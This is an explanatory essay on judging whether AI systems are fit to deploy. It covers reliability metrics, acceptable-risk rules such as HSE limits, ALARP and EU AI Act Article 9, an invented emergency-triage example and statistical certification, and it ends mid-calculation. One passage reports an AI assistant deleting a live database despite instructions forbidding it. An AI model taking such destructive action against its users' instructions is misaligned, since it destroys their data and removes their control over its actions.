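# Safe, reliable and acceptable AI: how to decide whether a system is fit to deploy

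## What safe, reliable and acceptable mean

Deploying an AI system means putting it into everyday use, as when a hospital starts using a program that reads scans or an airline lets a chatbot answer its customers. Someone first has to decide whether the system is fit for the job. Part of that decision is technical. Engineers can measure how often a system fails and how bad the failures are, as they have long done for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The rest is about whether the people who would use the system, or be affected by its results, accept it, though their reasons for accepting or refusing it may be good or poor.

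Technical soundness and public acceptance often don't go together. People may reject a system that affects them even though it passes its technical tests, and a popular system can make harmful mistakes for a long time before anyone notices. Engineers, ethicists and survey researchers each study part of the problem and use the same few words in different senses, so definitions have to come first.

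### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under stated conditions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has nearly the same definition. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. Operating conditions are the inputs, places and uses for which someone has tested and approved the system. If an engineer later changes the system's model, prompt or database, the earlier test results may no longer hold.

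How reliable a system is depends partly on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part has obviously failed, but the technician still does the wrong thing. Whether the system has failed depends on whether the definition covers only the software or the technician as well. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a human. By that definition, a cautious system that hands over a tenth of its cases can be more reliable than one that answers everything.

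High average accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may have changed the size of that gap, but capability and reliability are still different properties. One of the paper's measures, a consistency score, illustrates the difference. Run the same task many times and let p be the share of runs that succeed. The score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, which makes some sense because a user can plan around a tool that always fails at the same thing. But such an agent isn't reliable,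 so the definition has to mention the intended job as well as consistency.

### Safety

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

A reliable system can be unsafe. Suppose a hospital's written rule for chest pain is wrong for young women, and a program applies the rule flawlessly. The program does its intended job, but it will consistently send home patients it should not. Testing it against the written rule would not reveal the problem. An unreliable system can also be safe. Suppose a program that suggests appointment times crashes one morning in three. If the receptionist takes over whenever it crashes, no patient is harmed.

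Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and keep it out of their overall reliability score, so that high scores elsewhere cannot make up for rule violations. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of a hundred, with the worst possible severity each time, scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, which would look excellent if averaged with other scores.

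The difficult word in the definition is "unacceptable". The idea goes back at least to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the result of a study under the US National Academy of Sciences. Davis (1976), in *Public safety*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, pointed out that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk. The public or its representatives must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and a thing counts as safe only if they decide that it is. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the idea to AI, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli adds that one always has to ask to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations.

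This is also the official usage. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and ties what is tolerable to "the current values of society". ISO/IEC confirmed the guide as current in July 2025. The definition includes a value judgment, although the term sounds purely technical. Two engineers can therefore agree on every measurement and disagree about whether a system is safe, without either having made a mistake. A system can also stop being safe without changing, because the guide calls for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes a lower risk affordable.

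Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after all protective measures are in place. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and advise standards writers to avoid the word where possible ("protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet").

A reasonable objection to this is that acceptability takes benefits into account, while safety, as most people seem to use the word, doesn't. A climber may accept the risk of Everest for the sake of the summit without believing that the climb is safe. Whoever assesses a system for deployment should therefore state the estimated risk separately from the verdict on it, so that someone who weighs the benefits differently can still use the estimate.

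People also disagree about which harms count. ISO/IEC's definition covers damage to health, property and the environment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field of AI safety should cover every harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy, and not only the catastrophes on which many of its researchers concentrate. Habli is more reserved about broadening the term, but wants people to consider those harms systematically, whatever they are called. The label may matter a good deal for research funding, but it matters much less to someone deciding on a single deployment, provided that no harm is overlooked because each team assumed another was responsible for it.

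### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance means that people use a system, tolerate it or approve of it. Acceptability is a judgment about whether the system deserves this, for reasons such as fairness, consent and who bears the risk. Usage figures and surveys can establish acceptance but not acceptability, because people sometimes accept things that they haven't understood or that mainly hurt somebody else.

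Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that governing a risky technology requires studying both social acceptance and ethical acceptability, because each kind of study covers something the other misses. Taebi's test case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. The nearest town might vote in favour, but neighbours across the border and people who will live beside the waste in a thousand years have no vote. A study of local acceptance can therefore find support without addressing the hardest ethical questions. An ethical analysis can take the people without a vote into account, but it doesn't typically include the opinions of the people involved, and an analyst working alone may misjudge what matters to them.

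Taebi combines the two using wide reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. One compares considered judgments about particular cases with moral principles and background theories about the world, then revises any of them until they all fit together. Stakeholders' views can then correct the ethical analysis and be challenged by it, so neither a survey majority nor a philosopher's principle automatically settles the question. The method has no obvious stopping point, which is a drawback for a manager who must decide by a launch date.

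Acceptance itself also needs dividing up, because people may have at least three different things in mind:

- Using a system as a tool. Here people mostly care whether it is useful and easy to handle.
- Having decisions delegated to it, including decisions about themselves. Now trust matters more, along with the chance to get an explanation and have a mistake corrected.
- Its spread through society, with whatever that does to jobs, public debate or the environment.

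One person can give three different answers without contradicting themselves. A translator might use translation software daily, object to a court relying on it in an asylum hearing, and think its spread is bad for the profession. A survey finding that most people "accept AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the respondents had in mind. The person who uses a tool can also be different from the person it affects. When a social worker uses a note-taking tool, for example, the notes are about the family.

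Scheer and Sonnberger, who study technology and risk, argue that when people accept or refuse a technology, they are fundamentally responding to the actors behind it. If they are right, people could accept the same software more readily from a trusted public hospital than from an insurance company, and a survey that describes only the software would not detect that difference.

### Four combinations

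Reliability and acceptance can occur together, separately or not at all.

Flight-control software in airliners is both reliable and accepted. It isn't AI in the current sense, but it illustrates the standard involved. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and passengers board without thinking about the code. Self-driving cars are the best-known candidate for reliability without acceptance, since many people distrust them even where they crash less often than human drivers.

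People often accept AI systems that are unreliable. A chatbot that Air Canada offered its customers gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which led to the legal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Pan and colleagues also cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Professionals let these errors through, so expertise does not reliably prevent them.

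The AI assistant of the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding this. In that instance, the system was neither reliable nor accepted, since the user had refused the action in advance and it went ahead anyway.

Of the four combinations, acceptance without reliability is probably the most dangerous, because people go on using the system and the harm accumulates. Reliability without acceptance also does harm, because accidents happen that the system would have prevented, but this harm is nearly invisible. A system that is both reliable and accepted can still be unsafe, as the chest-pain program above could be even if it were perfectly reliable and well liked by its doctors.

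### An invented example: the health line

This example and its figures are invented. A medical advice line takes 200,000 calls a year, of which 2,000 are emergencies. Nurses currently sort the calls and miss 5% of the emergencies, which means they send those callers to a routine appointment or tell them to wait. The managers are considering having an AI system sort the calls instead. The system misses 3% of the emergencies. Of the 2,000 emergencies, 200 come from callers who are not native speakers of the line's language.

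| Emergency calls | Number per year | Nurses miss | AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 1,800 | 90 (5%) | 40 (2.2%) |
| Not native speakers | 200 | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| All | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 60 (3%) |

Overall, the AI system misses 40 fewer emergencies a year. It misses 50 fewer among native speakers, but among everyone else the number of missed emergencies doubles from 10 to 20. Habli warns that focusing on overall performance hides this kind of context.

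Accuracy across all calls would be even more misleading. A program that labelled every call as routine would be right about 198,000 of 200,000 calls, or 99%, and would miss every emergency. The definition of failure has to count missed emergencies, and a fuller one would also count false alarms, since each may send out an ambulance that somebody else needs.

Whether the AI system is safe depends on which risks are judged unacceptable, as Lowrance argued, so the measurements in the table can't settle the question alone. The system passes if it only has to do at least as well as the nurses overall, but fails if it has to do at least as well as them for every group of callers.

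A satisfaction survey wouldn't settle it either. Callers who aren't native speakers make up a tenth of the emergencies, so their experience would barely change the average, and a caller whose emergency the system missed may never learn that a nurse would have caught it. Taebi worries about this gap in acceptance studies. But it would also be a mistake to decide for these callers that they must object. They might accept some extra risk for an answer in their own language at three in the morning, or they might find the idea insulting, so somebody has to ask them.

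The managers first set a risk limit, a stated level of risk or failure above which they may not deploy the system. They do this before seeing any test results, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be set just above the system's score. Then they test the system against the limit under the conditions in which it will actually work. Next they find out what nurses, callers and the wider public accept, and whether these people still hold those views after looking closely at how the system behaves. The managers then consider all the evidence together and decide whether to deploy the system everywhere, only for some calls, or not at all. If they deploy it, they keep monitoring it, with an agreed point at which they will switch it off, because the software, the callers and the nurses' habits will keep changing.

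## Choosing a rule for how much risk is acceptable

Before the managers of the health line can set a risk limit, they need a rule for deciding what kind of limit to set. The AI system does better than the nurses overall but worse for callers who aren't native speakers, so the decision depends largely on which rule the managers choose.

Six rules are in common use:

- Fixed limit: the risk must stay below a stated number, whatever the benefits.
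- No worse than what it replaces: the system must do at least as well as the people or equipment now doing the job.
- No group worse off: it must do at least as well as they do for every group of people it affects.
- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): whoever creates the risk must go on reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
- As far as possible: they must go on reducing it until they run out of ways to do so, whatever the cost.
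- Costs against benefits: a system or a safeguard is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total costs.

### Inferring what people tolerate, or asking them

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the acceptable level of risk from accident statistics. His method, known as revealed preference, assumes that a society that has lived with cars, mines and airliners for decades has shown by its behaviour how much risk it will accept for a given benefit. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists Starr's main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones, and the acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit. The risk of dying from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for other risks.

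Otway and Cohen then repeated the calculations on Starr's own data and found little support for his mathematical results. The cube law came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. But a miner in a perfectly safe mine would still earn a wage, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, and the relation between risk and the remaining pay became roughly a straight line. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them (natural hazards) arbitrarily because it had no measurable benefit. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, while another reading of official statistics gave about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves, the voluntary and involuntary ones crossed, so the ratio between them could not be a constant thousand. They still thought that choice and personal control matter to people,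 but they doubted that anyone could measure how much in this way.

Accident records also can't show what people believed about a risk when they took it, and usage figures for chatbots have the same gap.

For their 1978 study *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits and others the risks. All of them then said how many times safer or riskier each item would have to be to reach the limit of acceptable risk, above which society should take serious action. They mostly found current risks too high. Their ratings of current risk and benefit were only weakly related, but the level of risk they called acceptable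 rose with benefit. So Starr was probably right that people accept more risk for more benefit, even if the cube law was wrong.

The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, which reflected two factors. "Dread" covered risks that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. "Unknown" covered risks that are new, delayed, poorly understood and involuntary. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years, and the same two factors still explained it. However, dread had become more influential and now had more to do with lack of choice and control. On average, participants scored the risk of nuclear power at 64 and of motor vehicles at 50, though cars kill and injure far more people.

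Both samples were small, and AI wasn't on the list. Still, the findings give reason to doubt any rule that counts only deaths. Callers to the health line can't choose who sorts their call and can't do much about a mistake, so they might want the AI system to do better than the nurses by some margin. The managers can't work out from either study how big that margin should be.

### A fixed numerical limit

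The best-known numbers come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, sorts risks into three bands.

| Band | Risk of death per person per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, save in exceptional cases |
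| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP and comes up for regular review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

The stricter limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society. Lack of choice therefore makes the limit ten times stricter, whereas Starr's factor was a thousand.

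HSE considers one in a million very low because the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in a hundred per year. The same figure has a less principled origin in the United States. An article on the economics website Econlib traces it to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was practically zero, and points out that each of us runs about that risk of dying every hour. Critics in the United States complained that regulators applied it to an imaginary person who lives within two hundred metres of a plant for seventy years. This complaint applies less to HSE, which uses one in a million as the level below which it mostly does not intervene, rather than as a maximum.

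HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many deaths. An accident that kills 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. At that frequency, an accident that kills exactly 50 people causes an expected 0.01 deaths a year (50 ÷ 5,000), so the rule is far stricter than a simple count of deaths would suggest. HSE based the limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites.

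The idea behind it does carry over to software, because copies of a program can all fail together. Nurses are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once. Suppose a fault made the health line's system miss every emergency, and one miss in ten were fatal. With 2,000 emergencies a year, the fault would kill 50 people in three months if nobody noticed it. If forty such lines used the same program, it would kill 50 in a little over two days.

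A fixed limit has the advantage that nobody can argue it away by pointing to benefits, but it is easy to misuse. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry misuses such targets. HSE calls its numbers guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", since most industries do much better and public concern often settles whether a risk is acceptable first. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, for example, the government introduced licensing for providers of adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

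The health line's managers also have to decide which group of people to divide the deaths by. Assume again that one miss in ten is fatal, that 20,000 of the 200,000 callers aren't native speakers, and that each caller calls once a year. The AI system's 60 misses then mean 6 deaths among 200,000 callers, or 1 in about 33,000, which is within the limit for the public. For callers who aren't native speakers, the risk is 2 deaths among 20,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is exactly on the limit. Dividing the 6 deaths by the two million people who live in the region would give 1 in about 333,000, and all three figures are correct. The managers also couldn't simply copy HSE's limits, because HSE wrote them for hazards that a business creates, whereas a caller with chest pain is in danger before anyone picks up the phone.

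### Comparing the system with what it replaces

Comparing the AI system with the nurses avoids most of these problems, because the managers don't need to estimate how many misses are fatal or put a price on a life. The system misses 60 emergencies a year and the nurses miss 100, so it passes. Rejecting it out of caution would mean 40 more missed emergencies a year.

The rule's weakness is that it assumes the present standard is good enough. If the nurses were exhausted and missed 15% of emergencies, a system that missed 14% would pass, although hiring more nurses might be better. British law on self-driving cars sets a higher standard by comparing them with careful and competent drivers. The rule also requires the organisation to know how often its staff fail, which it may never have measured. There is no human record to compare with for the worst accidents that people fear from the most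 capable general-purpose models.

The same system fails the rule that no group may be worse off, because it has 20 misses against 10 among callers who aren't native speakers. The argument for this stricter rule is that the extra people harmed get nothing from the improvement for everyone else. HSE makes the related point that a hazard with a low average risk can still cause public concern if it falls unfairly on vulnerable groups.

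But the rule gives every group a veto, and keeping the nurses here would mean 50 more missed emergencies among native speakers to avoid 10 among other callers. The result also depends on how finely the managers divide people up. If a new system were exactly as good as the old one for each of ten groups, chance alone would make it look worse for about half of them in any given year. I would treat a failure under this rule as a reason to look for another design before rejecting the system. If the AI system sorted only native speakers' calls and nurses took the rest, the line would miss 40 + 10 = 50 emergencies, fewer than under either plan, and no group would be worse off than with nurses alone.

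### As low as reasonably practicable

A system can satisfy every rule so far and still be more dangerous than it needs to be. ALARP therefore requires whoever creates the risk to justify not reducing it further. HSE expects them to follow established good practice first. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major chemical sites. It then has the operator list what else would reduce the risk and explain why it hasn't been done. The operator can reject a measure as too expensive only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

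To check this, HSE divides the cost of a safeguard by the money value of the harm it prevents. The result is the proportion factor:

proportion factor = cost ÷ (deaths avoided × value of avoiding one death)

HSE valued avoiding one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. In the tolerable band, it assumes that the operator must pay for safety measures at least up to the value of their benefit (a factor of 1), and more as the risk approaches the unacceptable band. HSE mentions 10 as a suggested upper value but acknowledges that it is unclear how the factor should rise with risk.

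Suppose the health line could have a nurse listen again to calls where the AI system's confidence is low. This safeguard would cost £400,000 a year and prevent 20 misses. If one miss in ten is fatal, it would avoid 2 deaths, at £200,000 each. The proportion factor is £400,000 ÷ (2 × £1.65 million), or about 0.12, so ALARP requires the safeguard. ALARP would still require it if it cost £3.3 million a year, and perhaps even £33 million if the risk were near the unacceptable band. At £400,000, the cost would equal the benefit if about one miss in eighty were fatal, so the guess of one in ten could be far too high without changing the answer.

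Meeting ALARP doesn't depend on whose emergencies the safeguard catches, though. If all 20 were native speakers', the line would have met its ALARP duty and the other callers would be no better off. For the system to pass the rule on groups, at least 10 of the 20 would have to be the other callers' emergencies. The organisation that pays for a safeguard also usually calculates whether it is worth the cost, which gives it a reason to overstate that cost.

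### As far as possible

Taking cost out of the rule removes that temptation, at least on paper. The European Commission tried this with medical devices, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. The international standard on risk management had treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. After the Commission objected in 2010, the standards body clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk without regard to economic considerations.

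The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs and benefits, but in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" in this context means something close to current good industry practice. A rule that sounds stricter than ALARP can therefore end up requiring only what most companies already do.

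The rule has some value as a signal. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that it may discourage companies from settling every doubt in favour of their own budget. But a safeguard can also take away the benefit it was meant to protect, which is why speed limits are not set at five kilometres an hour. A health line on which three nurses checked every call might be very accurate but leave people waiting for an hour.

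### Weighing costs against benefits

If some trade-off is unavoidable, one could make it openly and drop the extra weight that ALARP gives to safety. *Risk Within Reason* gives the main argument for this, which is that society overreacts to small but vivid risks, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about ordinary ones, such as driving and diet. Money spent on the vivid risks could save more lives elsewhere. On this view, the dread that Fischhoff and colleagues found is at least partly a mistake that policy should correct.

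On the health line, the AI system prevents 40 misses and so about 4 deaths a year, worth £6.6 million at HSE's 2008 figure. It passes if it costs less than that to run. The estimate of 4 deaths is a net figure, in which five fewer deaths a year among native speakers outweigh one additional death among callers who aren't native speakers.

*Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) compares cost-benefit analysis with two other standards of precaution, a safe level and feasibility, and distinguishes choices that affect one person from choices that affect several. Someone who has a painful operation to avoid a worse illness bears the pain and gets the benefit, but when one caller dies so that five others live, nobody is compensated for the loss. HSE has a more practical objection, which is that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, while society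 won't accept some risks whatever the benefit.

This disagreement probably has no general solution, but an organisation doesn't have to pick a single rule. HSE combines several. It sets a fixed limit on risk, above which benefits don't count. Below that limit, how far to reduce risk depends on the costs and benefits. Good practice is the minimum everywhere. The health line could similarly use the nurses' record for each group as the limit and apply ALARP below it, but the managers might then have to refuse a system that would save lives overall.

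### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, leaves most of this choice open. Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in employment, education, policing and essential services. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must then be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who decides this or what level of risk is acceptable. The provider will usually make the first judgement, and it has an obvious interest in finding the risk acceptable.

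Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's 2021 draft for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", the phrase that had caused the trouble with medical devices. The draft even left out a qualification in the device rules that protects the balance of benefit and risk. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added a reasonableness criterion and involved outside participants, and suggested ALARP as a compromise. They argued that ALARP suits AI because some AI harms are unlikely but very serious, and the effort ALARP requires can grow faster than the risk. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say, because technical standards bodies have little experience with human rights and consist largely of industry insiders.

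The final text met them about halfway.

| | Commission's draft | Parliament's amendments | Final Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| How far to reduce risk by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Outside participants | None named | Experts and stakeholders, when relevant | None named |
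| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against risk measures | Not mentioned |

The Commission has no history of interpreting "technically feasible" literally, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino count in the phrase's favour. Taken literally, though, it leaves no room for cost, and they thought it workable only alongside other references to reasonableness. Article 9 keeps some of these. It covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information, and it refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. A provider could base an ALARP-like argument on these words but couldn't be sure that a court would agree. The nearest thing to a rule on groups is a duty to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people, which is much weaker than a requirement to leave none of them worse off.

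Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), object to the Act's whole approach, arguing that it conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk and that public trust depends on much more than a finding that the risks are acceptable. The health line could have a defensible miss rate and still not deserve trust, for instance if its managers hid failures they knew about. A provider can therefore comply with Article 9 without knowing whether people will, or should, rely on its system.

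Technical standards are meant to make "acceptable" more concrete. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the standards that support the Act, including those on risk management. The work wasn't complete in 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay". It does not change the wording of Article 9, but it allows the Commission to limit how far the article applies to AI in certain products where existing product law protects people at least as well.

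The same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act's list includes systems that classify emergency calls, so a health line in an EU country would probably face the earlier date, unless its software counted as a medical device.

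Even then, the EU's AI Act doesn't give the managers a numerical threshold. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but leaves providers to define them. For the health line, one such threshold would be that the system may miss at most 5% of emergencies, the rate at which nurses miss them now, both among all callers and within each language group.

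## Testing whether the system stays within the limit

The health line's managers can only estimate the AI system's true miss rate, both overall and in each language group, because the system will go on to handle calls it wasn't tested on. They run it on a sample of emergency calls and infer whether the true rate is likely to be below their 5% limit. Sometimes they will conclude that the rate is below the limit when it isn't, so they have to decide in advance the largest chance of that mistake they will accept. Statisticians call this chance α, and an α of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence.

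### How many cases a test needs

The simplest test allows no failures at all. Suppose the system's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, δ. One case then goes well with probability 1 − δ, and n independent cases all go well with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. The test is strict enough if such a system would get through it with a probability of at most α:

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α

For small δ, the natural logarithm of 1 − δ is very close to −δ, which gives

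n ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ δ

| Failure limit (δ) | Failure-free cases for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | about 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, while a limit ten times stricter makes it ten times as long.

The health line could therefore pass its system after 59 emergencies without a miss. But this test would reject most good systems. One with a true miss rate of 3% would get through 59 emergencies without a miss only about one time in six (0.97⁵⁹). To give a good system a fair chance, the managers have to allow some misses, and then they need more cases. Statisticians call the chance that a good system passes the power of the test. For a limit p₀ of 5%, a true rate p₁ of 3%, 95% confidence and 80% power, the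 usual formula is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 630

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that match the chosen confidence and power. The system passes if it misses no more than 22 of the 630 emergencies. If its true rate were 4%, the same calculation would give about 2,740, more than the line receives in a year.

Testers can pick the 630 emergencies out of recorded calls and ignore the other 99%. However, the archive labels a call an emergency only if somebody eventually recognised it as one, so the 630 exclude any that everyone missed. Wrong labels can also distort a result. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their benchmarks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models' accuracy was clearly higher on the 26. A test can't establish a failure rate of one in a thousand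 if 1% of its reference answers are wrong.

### The smaller group

Only about 63 of the 630 emergencies would come from callers who aren't native speakers. Suppose the system misses 6 of them, or 9.5%. The textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the result as following a normal curve, gives a 95% range of about 2% to 17%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this formula is unreliable for small samples and recommends Wilson's method or a Bayesian one instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ranks Wilson's method among the two best for small samples of passes and failures. For these callers, Wilson's method gives a range of about 4% to 19%.

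That range includes 5%, so the test hasn't settled whether the system is within the limit for this group. A system with a true rate of exactly 5% would miss six or more of 63 emergencies about 9% of the time. Whether the managers deploy the system depends on the burden of proof. If they deploy unless the test proves that the system exceeds the limit, they will deploy this one, even though in this example it really misses 10% of these callers' emergencies. If they require proof that the rate is below 5%, they will hold it back. The second rule is safer, but with so few calls, managers who followed it would also hold back nearly every good system.

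To test this group properly, the managers would need 630 emergencies from it, and the line gets 200 of those a year. They could use three years of recordings or borrow some from other advice lines. They would then have to weight the two groups 90 to 10 when working out the overall rate. Even a system with a 3% rate in both groups would pass both tests only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they might want even larger samples.

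Running each of the 63 recordings ten times would produce 630 results, but not the evidence of 630 callers. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average over M cases with N runs each as

v ÷ M + q ÷ (M × N)

Here v is how much the true success rate varies between cases, and q is the average variation between runs of the same case. More runs of each case reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks understated the standard error by a factor of 2.9.

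### A certificate in two stages

Counting failures works well enough for a limit of 5%. For a limit of one in a billion, a computer could process the 4.6 billion pictures required, but nobody has that many representative pictures labelled with correct answers. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme meant to reach such limits. The scheme is modelled on aviation, which has a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

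In Stage One, a public authority fixes two numbers and publishes them before any testing. The first, δ, is the failure limit. The second, ε, sets the range of inputs the system must handle correctly, defined by how far an input may differ from a normal one, for example through sensor noise or different phrasing.

In Stage Two, the developer tests the system against these numbers with two statistical tools. RoMA comes from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, and its extension from Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*. The procedure for a system that recognises pedestrians would be:

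1. Take a picture that the system classifies correctly and make about a thousand altered copies, none of them changed by more than ε.
2. Run the system on each copy and record its confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation (Box-Cox) and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
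4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the scores to calculate how often an altered copy would push a wrong answer above a chosen level of confidence.
5. Repeat this for many pictures of pedestrians, average the results, and calculate a margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from the truth.
6. Grant the certificate if the upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than δ.

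In one example from Levy and Katz, the wrong-answer scores had a mean of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9%. A confidence of 60% is about 1.7 standard deviations above that mean, so about 4% of altered copies would produce a confident mistake. Levy and Katz ignore less confident mistakes because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low.

None of this requires access to the inside of the model, an advantage because exact methods work only on very small networks. An outside body could repeat the test after every update and confirm or overturn the certificate. The procedure needs confidence scores for a fixed set of answers, so it suits a system that sorts calls better than a chatbot that writes advice. The symbol δ means the failure limit in Levy and Perl's scheme, a confidence threshold in RoMA, and a permitted change in confidence in gRoMA.

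### Whether it can certify one in a billion

Levy and Perl apply the scheme to an automatic emergency-braking system. They adopt aviation's limit and divide it among causes of failure such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car would meet it:

total failure rate ≈ sum of (exposure to each condition × failure rate in that condition) ≤ δ

They present this as a proof of concept, and it includes no measured failure rate.

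The published tests of the tools are not nearly precise enough to check such a limit. For gRoMA, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz used 100 pictures per category and accepted a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is fifty million times a limit of one in a billion. Their network scored above 99.5% in every category, although it misclassified about 6% of ordinary test pictures. gRoMA skips any picture that the network gets wrong before anyone alters it, so a braking system could overlook one pedestrian in sixteen in perfect visibility and still score highly.

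Hoeffding's inequality is a further obstacle. For results between 0 and 1, it puts the chance that an average of n results is too low by t or more at no more than e^(−2nt²). Levy and Perl suggest using it to calculate in advance how many samples a developer needs for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. Setting t to 10⁻⁹ gives

n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

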